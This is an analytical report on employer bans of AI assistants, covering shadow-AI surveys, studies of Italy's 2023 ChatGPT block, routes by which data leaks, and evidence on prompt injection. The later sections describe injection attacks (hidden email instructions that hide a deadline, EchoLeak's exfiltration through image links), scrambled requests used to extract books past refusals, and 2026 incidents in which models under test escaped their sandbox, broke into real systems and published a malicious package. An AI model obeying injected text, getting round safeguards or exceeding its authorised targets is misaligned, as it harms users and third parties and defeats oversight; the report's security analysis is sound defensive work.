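None of these surveys reports separately on people whose employer has a total ban. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Five of the eight admitted using it secretly. Three participants said they used it on a personal laptop rather than their work computer, and one person with some authority over colleagues had "turned a blind eye" to their use.

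Eight people are too few to show how often staff disobey bans, and these eight had unusually strong reasons to disobey. One participant described using a screen reader to search a thousand lines of code character by character, which could take all day, when ChatGPT could point straight to the missing parentheses. Someone who would save only ten minutes a week has much less reason to risk their job. Another participant did obey, but found it hard to resist useful tools until the employer allowed some of them.

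The Australian interviews offer the best evidence that a strict block can work. Leaders at 26 of the 27 operators reported shadow AI, and the one exception had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. That leader reported seeing no unapproved use, but some may have gone undetected. Other leaders pointed out that staff can photograph a screen with their own phones. Several preferred to monitor public tools rather than block them because they feared a ban would move this use to personal devices, where "we can't see it at all".

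Leaders at these operators also saw unapproved use of chat tools, but not of agents. That is mildly reassuring, but the Osterman figures suggest that many organisations would not know if their staff were using unapproved agents.

The NCSC expects shadow AI to persist "where cyber security policies cannot meet business needs". Heaton (2026), in *Your policy is why they went around you*, infers that a firmer ban treats only the symptom and mostly makes the behaviour harder to see. Heaton's consultancy sells help with this problem, but other evidence fits the argument. Use of personal accounts fell as employers supplied managed ones, and in the Australian leaders' experience an approved tool reduces unapproved use without ending it.

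### When a ban backfires

A ban can cause more leaks than it prevents if enough staff switch to something riskier. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 employees would use an approved assistant, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a serious leak. The employer should expect ten leaks a year. If it bans the assistant and 30% of these employees secretly carry on with personal accounts, where the risk is 0.4%, it should expect 12 leaks a year from those 3,000 people. The 7,000 who obeyed would also lose a useful tool.

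Let *a* be the risk per person from approved use, *u* the risk per person from secret use and *s* the share of users who keep using the assistant secretly after a ban. The ban increases the total risk if *s* × *u* > *a*. With these figures, that happens if more than a quarter of users disobey.

This comparison is slightly biased against the ban because it assumes that everyone uses the approved tool when there is one. Suppose 10% would keep using their personal accounts anyway. Allowing the tool then leads to nine leaks from the 9,000 approved users and four from the other 1,000, for a total of 13, one more than under the ban. The comparison therefore depends on how many people use unapproved tools secretly because of the ban, not on how many use them in total.

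A ban that prevents leaks may still cost too much. If all 10,000 of an employer's staff would use the approved tool and only 10% would defy a ban, the ban cuts leaks from ten to four but takes the tool away from 9,000 people. If each of them would have gained $500 a year from it, the employer gives up $4.5 million to prevent six leaks, which makes sense only if the average leak costs more than $750,000. The simple rule of banning a tool when the expected loss exceeds the benefit doesn't account for secret use.

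Existing data can supply only part of what an employer would need:

- **The share who carry on secretly.** The figures of 44% and 71% mix workplaces with and without bans. The five in eight from Cha and colleagues' interviews is on the right question but comes from far too few people.
- **The risk of approved use.** Netskope's 3% of users a month is a rate of rule-breaking, not of serious leaks, and it combines managed and personal accounts.
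- **The risk of secret use.** None of these surveys or records measures it. It could well be higher than for approved use, because consumer accounts have weaker data terms and nobody is checking. But people who have to retype or photograph a document on their own phone may also share less of it.

Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibiting staff from bringing their own AI leaves the risk close to its baseline. Like the example above, this result depends on assumptions that the model can't confirm. An employer could learn more by first lifting its ban in a few randomly chosen departments and comparing their violations with those elsewhere, although it would still miss violations on private phones.

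### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority's order against ChatGPT took effect at the start of April 2023 and lasted four weeks. Because the order was sudden and covered the whole country, economists could treat it as a natural experiment, an event that creates roughly the conditions a researcher would otherwise have to arrange.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same period. Suppose the share of Italian developers publishing software on a given day fell from 10% to 7% after the ban, while the French share fell from 10% to 9% because Easter was approaching. Italy's share fell by 2 percentage points more than France's, and the researchers would attribute that difference to the ban. This is right only if Italy's share would have fallen by the same amount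 as France's without the ban. Researchers usually check whether the countries' shares moved together before the ban.

Three papers apply the method to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The first is *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The two economists replaced it in 2024 with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a larger study that reached a different conclusion. The third is *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

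| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,000 | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 27 March to 11 April | Four working days before the ban and four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two working days | No clear change in output; fewer issues closed | Productivity down 6.4% |
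| Less experienced users | Releases down among users with few followers | About 10% more likely to be active for two working days | Productivity down 15.2% |

The 50% fall in the first paper is a drop of about 1.2 percentage points, because only about 2.4% of the relevant users made a release (a finished version of a program that others can download) on a given day. The drop lasted only for the first two working days of the ban and was limited to users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Even for them, three broader measures of activity showed no clear change. The estimate is also very imprecise, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

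In their second paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT, and that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have given beginners wrong answers that they could not recognise. The paper cites a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect and users missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction. The pattern did not appear when the economists checked two other periods without a ban, including the week before Easter 2022.

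Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite, that beginners suffered most and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. They argue that a study of a few days is too short, because software development goes through longer cycles of writing, testing and feedback. That is reasonable, but it can't fully explain the difference, because they estimate a fall of about 8% across all users in the first week of the ban alone, while the other study found no clear overall change.

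The definitions may account for some of the disagreement. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half their sample, as less experienced, whereas Bonabi and colleagues looked at the quarter of users with the newest accounts. Both definitions would count an expert with a new account as a beginner. The main measures also differ, since one study recorded whether a person did anything productive on a given day and the other counted how many pieces of code and new projects they produced in a week. Neither measure shows how valuable the work was.

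The papers disagree about whether developers had alternatives. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, both after the ban, so Italians probably could not switch to either through official channels. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, stayed available. If many people had switched to it, the ban should have done less harm in the programming languages Copilot supported. The estimated fall was somewhat smaller in those languages than in others, 5.2% against 8.5%, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

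Many Italians at least looked for a way around the block, usually a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. In the 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day and by 21 points on average over the week. These points measure search interest relative to the period's peak, which Google sets at 100. Use of Tor bridges, which are harder-to-block entry points to the Tor anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

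Neither figure shows how many developers got back into ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues did not measure VPN use directly. They repeated their analysis for the first week only, assuming few people would have adopted a VPN by then, and got similar results. But the search data suggest that interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many developers were back within hours, the 6.4% understates what they would have lost under a ban that worked.

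This is weak evidence about workplace bans today. Italy blocked one consumer website for a month and left people free to use VPNs at home, while an employer can block a whole class of tools on its own machines indefinitely. The studies cover programmers working on public projects, not bankers or legislative aides.

The technology has also changed greatly since Italy's 2023 ban, which removed an early chatbot that was four months old and often wrong about code. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 47% of US employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools by the second quarter of 2026, up from 41% a quarter earlier. Banning all assistants would probably harm such organisations far more than the 2023 ban harmed Italian programmers. Banning a single product might harm them less, because staff now have several good substitutes.

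## Evidence on whether data given to assistants leaks

The case for banning chatbots depends largely on how often data leaks and who ends up with it. Text that an employee gives an assistant could spread in four main ways: a later model could repeat it, a fault or break-in at the supplier could expose it, a court could demand it, or the institution's own assistant could show it to the wrong colleague. Prompt injection can also leak data, mostly through agents.

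### Samsung's leak and its ban

Samsung's leak in 2023 is the best-known case, but there is no public evidence that the data went any further than OpenAI. The company had blocked ChatGPT at work until 11 March 2023, when its semiconductor division began to allow it. Within 20 days employees had entered confidential material three times, according to Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, the Korean magazine report that broke the story:

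- One employee pasted in the source code of a program that downloads measurements of chip-making equipment, and asked ChatGPT to fix an error.
- Another pasted in code that identifies defective equipment and asked for a more efficient version.
- A third recorded a meeting on a phone, turned the recording into text with an app from the Korean company Naver, and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes. Naver had presumably received the recording before OpenAI received the text.

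Samsung then capped each question at 1,024 bytes, or about 170 words of English, and warned staff that it could not retrieve anything they had entered. It banned generative AI tools on 1 May and later called the ban temporary, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023).

Samsung's code and minutes certainly reached OpenAI's servers, which was already a leak because Samsung had told staff not to enter private information. Jeong's report treats the material as having become training data, but OpenAI may not have trained on these chats, though its terms allowed it to. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 768* describes a "purported breach of confidentiality". No competitor is known to have seen the code, but this is only mildly reassuring because a competitor that had it would be unlikely to say so.

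Samsung's phone and appliance division did not open ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to all its staff until 12 June 2026. About 2,500 of them had tried the assistants that April and May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. The semiconductor division, where the leak happened, was already using Claude and added ChatGPT on 12 June, TechBriefly (2026) reports.

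Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all of Samsung's staff in Korea would get the enterprise version of ChatGPT and Codex, an agent that writes and reviews code. Samsung had banned ChatGPT after employees pasted source code into it, but its engineers can now have Codex work on that code directly.

Samsung apparently did not conclude that its fears in 2023 had been mistaken. Its pilot measured how useful the tools were and which ones staff preferred, according to the press accounts, and Samsung was still writing its rules for their use in May. The product had changed, however, and now came with enterprise controls over data and access. Samsung also had a commercial reason to be friendly, because it is working with OpenAI to supply memory chips.

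### Memorisation of training data

A competitor could have obtained Samsung's code if OpenAI had trained a model on it and the model had later reproduced it. Training adjusts a language model's weights to make each next word of the training text more probable. If the same passage appears often enough, the model may give each of its words a probability close to 1 and be able to reproduce the passage. Researchers call this memorisation.

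Researchers measure leakage of training data by extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, which uses a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly.

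Reproducing 50 tokens exactly is a demanding test. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99% and picks tokens according to those probabilities, it will get all 50 right about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). At 90% per token, the figure falls to 0.5%, but someone who asks 200 times would still have a 64% chance of getting the passage at least once. Some newer measures therefore estimate how many attempts an extraction would take, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

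A model can also reproduce text it has not memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to repeat a passage already in the prompt. Capable models did this equally well with passages from outside their training data, so a high success rate was not evidence of memorisation. Researchers therefore need to compare a model's success on training text with its success on similar text it has never seen.

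Fortune reported that Amazon warned employees about ChatGPT early on, partly because some of its answers had looked similar to internal data. This resemblance is weak evidence of a leak, because programmers who solve the same problem often write similar code, and a model trained on public code may well do the same.

Language models can, however, memorise text from their training data. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document. They later found that models memorise more as they get larger and as passages recur more often in the training data. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to produce training text by asking it to repeat a word endlessly.

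Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers sent many scrambled versions of the request, with odd capitals and symbols in place of letters, until one got through. They then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

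| Model | Scrambled requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them. They mostly picked books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, but most of their experiments on 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. All four models are now old, but the results show that commercial safeguards did not reliably prevent extraction.

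An employee's document is much harder to extract from a model than a famous novel. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, whereas a document that someone pastes into one chat may appear in the training data once, if at all. Ahmed and colleagues also knew how each book began, while a stranger would not know the first lines of Samsung's program. Nasr and colleagues did not need to know any of the text beforehand, but they could not choose which text their attack extracted.

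Some earlier estimates suggest that models memorise 0.1% to 10% of the sequences in their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cautions that these are averages for particular models, datasets and methods, so they don't give the odds that a single pasted memo will be memorised. None of these extraction studies looked for text that employees had typed into a chat. The risk for one document is probably very small, though a password that appears in hundreds of pasted files would be more likely to leak.

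Enterprise terms that exclude training remove even this risk if the supplier keeps its promise, because a model can't memorise text it was never trained on. Gordon reports that OpenAI announced such terms for business subscribers about a week before Samsung's ban, but did not yet have an enterprise version of ChatGPT to sell. Personal accounts remain exposed. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports that many AI companies say they train on users' conversations.

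### Supplier faults and breaches

Suppliers have exposed customers' conversations several times. In March 2023, according to OpenAI, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's chats and possibly the first message of a new conversation. To save time, OpenAI's servers kept users' recent data in a cache and reused a pool of connections to it. If someone's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. OpenAI had just made a change that greatly increased cancellations.

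The same fault may have revealed the names, addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, though OpenAI believes that very few people's details reached anyone else. Three months later, the US House of Representatives chose Plus over the free version for its privacy features, but those features would not have protected the subscribers' details.

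In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password "within minutes" of starting to look, Fortune (2025) reported. The database contained a large number of chats, along with secret keys for DeepSeek's systems, and anyone who found it could have taken full control of it.

Several more cases came to light in the autumn of 2026:

- **302.ai.** This AI platform left 17.6 million files exposed, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). There were business documents among them, Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, adds. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal took anything.
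- **ChatGPT.** Researchers found that a user who merely opened a link to a shared chat could lose all their private conversations, and even control of the account. The chat contained a chart that ran an attacker's code on the ChatGPT website while the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October, eight days after the researchers reported it, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). They had tested it only on their own accounts.
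- **Fireworks AI.** In November this company, which runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed its second security incident. It had exposed customer data and some conversations with Notion AI, the assistant in a popular workplace app, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.

Only OpenAI in 2023 and Fireworks are known to have exposed data in an actual incident. In the other cases, researchers showed that a stranger could have read people's chats, but not that a criminal did. The five cases also don't show how often leaks happen, because nobody publishes how many conversations suppliers handle and how many they expose.

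The Fireworks case is the most worrying for an institution that relies on enterprise contracts. Some conversations of Notion's customers leaked from another company, which many of those customers had probably never heard of. An institution therefore needs to know which other companies will handle its prompts and whether those companies have also promised to delete them.

### Retention and court orders

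In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, although the company's security had not failed. OpenAI told customers that the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as organisations that connected their own software to its models without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the education version. Paying for a business account did not guarantee exemption, because Team was a business plan. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

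Data that a company keeps for a court is much less exposed than data in an open database, because few people can see it. The later sample of 20 million conversations went to the other side's lawyers, with identifying details removed. Removing those details protects individuals better than companies, because a chip design is just as useful to a competitor without the engineer's name on it.

Zero retention is the strongest protection against such an order, since the supplier has nothing to preserve. But an employer that keeps its own record of staff conversations may have to produce it in a lawsuit, as it would its emails. An enterprise tier gives the employer more control over these records, but a court can still order their disclosure.

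### Assistants that ignore internal limits

An assistant can also mishandle data that never leaves the institution's approved systems. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label an email confidential and set rules to keep Copilot from processing it. In January 2026 Microsoft discovered that Copilot Chat was summarising some of these emails anyway, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The fault affected drafts and sent mail but not inboxes, though a sent reply often includes the message it answers.

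Microsoft said that the emails involved in the Copilot bug were the user's own and that nobody gained access to anything they were not already allowed to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Some headlines had made the bug sound like a leak to other people. DIGIT reports that Microsoft has since corrected the fault for enterprise customers worldwide.

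If Microsoft is right, no colleague read anyone else's email. It was still a data leak, because Copilot processed emails that the institution had blocked it from processing. For example, if a law firm had promised a client that no AI would process the client's documents, the fault could have made the firm break that promise even if no person saw the summaries.

A more ordinary problem can arise when an assistant works as intended and respects every file permission, but some of those permissions are wrong. Suppose someone saved a spreadsheet of salaries years ago in a folder that the whole company can open, and nobody has noticed because nobody has had reason to look there. An employee who asks a connected assistant what managers earn may now get the answer in seconds.

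Both problems require access to the company's files, which a chatbot on a public website doesn't have. An approved enterprise assistant can cause either one because much of its value comes from searching mail and documents.

### IBM's figures on shadow AI

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that one organisation in five had a breach involving shadow AI, meaning AI used without approval, and that high levels of shadow AI added $670,000 to the cost of a breach. Warnings about unapproved AI often cite these figures, but neither shows that staff use of chatbots causes leaks.

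All 600 organisations in the study had suffered a data breach, so the 20% is a share of breached organisations only. The study also can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, because it included no unbreached organisations for comparison. Of the organisations that reported a security incident involving shadow AI, only 44% said it had compromised data.

The $670,000 is the difference between the average cost of a breach at organisations with a lot of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with little or none ($4.07 million). Both averages include breaches in which shadow AI played no part. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost only about $200,000 more than the overall average. IBM also associates the adoption of AI tools in general with an extra $194,000, so by this measure the employer's approval of a tool makes little difference.

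Other differences between the two groups could explain the gap. Breaches in the United States cost $10.22 million on average, and American organisations made up 11% of the sample, which implies an average of about $3.7 million elsewhere. If 16% of the organisations with a lot of shadow AI were American, compared with 6% of the others, that difference alone would produce a gap of about $650,000. IBM does not report these shares, but it acknowledges that its sample was not scientific and that factors it left out might explain its results.

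The following year, shadow AI featured in 43% of security incidents, more than twice the earlier share, and the average cost of those breaches also rose, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These increases are poor evidence that any given use has become more dangerous, because IBM studies different organisations each year, more employees now use AI, and security teams may be looking harder for it.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which covers attacks on AI systems, is more useful to an institution choosing a product. The most common causes it reports were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Incident rates were similar for open-source models and those from outside vendors. IBM sells security software, so it benefits from concern about all of these risks, but the similar rates suggest that banning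 one vendor's model would achieve little if the systems around its replacement were just as weak.

### Bans compared with a change of service tier

| Route | Would a ban on public chatbots prevent it? | Would a different service tier prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats training text | Yes, if staff obey | Yes, if the terms exclude training and the supplier keeps to them |
| A fault or break-in at the supplier | Yes, if staff obey | Partly; zero retention leaves less to steal, but chats can still leak while the supplier or its contractors process them |
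| A court demands the supplier's records | Yes, if staff obey | Largely; the 2025 order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, and zero retention leaves little to hand over |
| The institution's own assistant shows too much | No | No; a tier that connects to mail and files can make it more likely |

A ban would protect more completely against the first three routes if everyone obeyed it. A better tier protects nearly as well against training and court orders, and gives staff less reason to use personal accounts.

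Buying enterprise accounts is also likely to cost less than banning the tool. If an account costs $300 a year and saves each of 10,000 employees $500 worth of time, the employer gains $2 million a year by buying the accounts instead of imposing a ban. IBM put the average cost of a breach in 2026 at $4.99 million, so a ban would save money only if the accounts would cause a breach of that size more often than about once every two and a half years.

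This comparison applies better to an ordinary office than to a chip designer or a defence ministry, where a single document could be worth far more than IBM's average. Even these institutions could keep their few most sensitive files out of every assistant and let staff use an enterprise tier for the rest. They would also need to correct their file permissions before connecting the assistant to anything, since neither a ban on public chatbots nor a better contract would fix them.

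## Evidence on prompt injection and agents that exceed their instructions

Better contract terms do little to stop an agent from obeying hidden instructions or going further than its user intended. Most of the evidence on hidden instructions comes from controlled tests, while the evidence on overreach comes largely from accidents in 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' systems.

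### Attack success rates

Researchers usually measure prompt injection by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The rate depends heavily on the test design, so the same defence can look almost perfect in one test and useless in another.

Repeated attempts can make prompt injection likely to succeed even when each attempt rarely works. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

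Test results also depend on the attacker's method. A fixed test replays a list of known attacks and is easy to run and repeat, while an adaptive attacker keeps revising the attack based on the agent's responses until something works, as a real criminal might.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran for a month in spring 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, adapting their attacks as they went. The agents did 44 simulated jobs under explicit rules, such as never showing one patient another's medical records.

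Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (3.4%) got an agent to break a rule. Every model failed repeatedly. In direct attacks, the participant argued with the agent in conversation. In indirect attacks, the instructions were hidden in material from a third party, like the line on the café's web page. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets, so these comparisons are imperfect, but they support treating an agent that reads outside material as riskier than a chatbot that receives messages only from its user.

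The researchers then tried a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attack broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model, and for most models ten attacks were enough in nearly all jobs. These rates are high partly because every attack had already worked at least once, but they mean that an attacker can start with attacks that worked for other people.

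Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition that used only indirect attacks. To succeed, an attacker usually also had to keep any sign that something had gone wrong out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Instructions in a marketing email lead it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal answer and misses the deadline.

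The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower figures aren't evidence that agents had improved since 2025, because the two competitions used different definitions of success and different totals to calculate the rates.

An average rate also doesn't show where a model is weak. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, and in 24 of those scenarios no attempt succeeded. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attempts. The weaknesses were apparently concentrated in particular tasks. An institution would learn more by testing the tasks it plans to give an agent than by comparing models' average rates.

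### Adaptive attacks and developers' own figures

Defences often do far better in their inventors' tests than against a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to make a model break its rules). Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the new attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

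Two of the defences are meant to keep the model's attention on its user's request. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted material. A fixed set of attacks got past them as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human contestants also found hundreds of attacks that worked.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested each defence by itself, whereas a commercial product may combine several, so their results don't measure any product's failure rate. But they are a good reason to discount a supplier's security claim that is based on tests against a fixed list of attacks.

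Developers publish some results in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and known risks. Comparing them is difficult:

- **GPT-5.6 Sol.** OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. An institution that wants an agent to read its email should look at the second figure.
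- **Claude Fable 5.** Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, in tests with 200 attempts per scenario, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the card.
- **Claude Mythos 5.** Anthropic reports that it had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Because Gray Swan is a separate company and tests other developers' models too, this is better evidence of relative progress than either company's internal figure.

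OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released newer models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are attempts by the user to misuse the model, so this claim does not directly show how the model handles a hostile email.

The figures above come from different tasks, attackers and safeguards, so 0.41% and 3.77% are not evidence that one company's agent is nine times safer. VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures and found that one published its rates for 1 to 200 attempts, with safeguards both on and off, while two others did not. Without those details, a buyer can't tell whether a low rate reflects a strong model or a weak attacker.

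### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Since no model resists every attack, security specialists also try to limit what a successful attack can do. One widely used rule is that an agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

An attacker can trick an agent into forwarding a user's messages only if the mailbox contains something worth stealing, the agent reads email from outsiders, and the agent has permission to send email.

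- **No private data.** An agent can research public websites in a session with no access to mail or files. A hostile page may still mislead it, but there is little for it to give away beyond the user's question.
- **No untrusted content.** An agent can work only on records that the institution wrote or checked itself. This is hard to arrange for a mailbox or a shared drive, because both fill up with other people's text.
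- **No way out.** An agent can read both mail and web pages if it cannot send messages, open outside links or load anything from an outside address.

The Senate's Copilot Chat has almost no access to private data. The House version searches mail and files, so by this rule its safety depends much more on blocking every way data could leave.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it. One such design uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes the steps. The second has no tools, reads the untrusted email and returns only the item the plan calls for, such as a date. A hidden instruction might corrupt the date but could not add a step that mails files to a stranger. The design suits a task like adding meetings to a calendar, but it suits "deal with whatever this email asks" much less well because the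 plan then has to depend on the email.

Breaking the combination prevents leaks but not all other harms. The assistant that hid the contract deadline did not need a way to send data out, and an agent could delete a folder without one. An institution also has to limit which records the agent can change and keep a way to reverse its changes.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how easily a designer can overlook a way for data to leave a system. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in early 2025 and published it that June. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the attack worked even if the employee never opened it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and put internal information into the web address of an image.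 The employee's browser would then contact that address automatically to load the image, sending the information with the request.

Copilot had no permission to send data to strangers, but displaying an image had the same effect. The researchers also got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, much as Nasr and colleagues later got past other defences. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak is evidence that a widely used, approved enterprise product was open to this attack, but there is no public evidence that a criminal used it.

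### Break-ins by models under test

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected and contained an AI agent that had compromised its infrastructure, according to Tredger's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (2026). The agent was OpenAI's. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that experimental models had escaped the safeguards around a test and gained access to systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and other organisations.

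Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that their environment was simulated. Because of a configuration error, they had internet access and broke into real systems. In one case, Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in these four cases, but it still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

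In EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack, an outsider wrote the harmful instruction and Copilot followed it as if it were legitimate. In the 2026 tests, the developers set the tasks, and the models exceeded their limits while trying to complete them. Isolating the test network from the outside world would have helped in these tests, but filtering emails for hidden instructions would not.

It is debatable how far these incidents apply to office work. Anthropic's models broke in while practising attacks, which a bank's agent that matches payments to invoices is not asked to do. But that agent may find a file locked or lack a permission it needs, and its user would want it to stop and ask.

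OpenAI built a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, so customers would probably have seen this behaviour less often.

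Zero observed failures is an encouraging but limited result, and its strength depends partly on the number of trials. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also now isolates such models more strictly during development, monitors everything they do and requires them to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, so it does not rely on their good behaviour alone.

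### Whether tests exaggerate the everyday risk

The competitions probably make agents look more dangerous than they are in an office. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what the employee would ask and which tools the agent had. Participants could also try as often as they liked, with a prize for success. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attack of this kind. TechRepublic similarly points out that OpenAI's figures are not the probability of a breach in real use.

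Actual harm is also hard to find. The best-known flaw in an office assistant has no known victims, and the break-ins of 2026 began in developers' tests, not during use by customers.

The main reply is that agents may read so much that even a low success rate would let some attacks through. Suppose 5,000 employees have agents, and each agent reads 100 items from outside the organisation every working day. If one item in 100,000 contains a competent attack, the agents would encounter about 1,250 attacks a year. About six of these would succeed at a success rate of 0.5%, and about 106 at a rate of 8.5%.

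The weak part of this estimate is the share of items that are hostile, which nobody has measured well. If it is one in 10 million, the safer model would be successfully attacked about once in 16 years and the weaker one about once a year. That change in the assumed share changes the estimate a hundredfold, whereas choosing the best model in the competition over the worst changes it only 17-fold. The share may also rise, because attackers will make more effort as more agents gain access to money and files.

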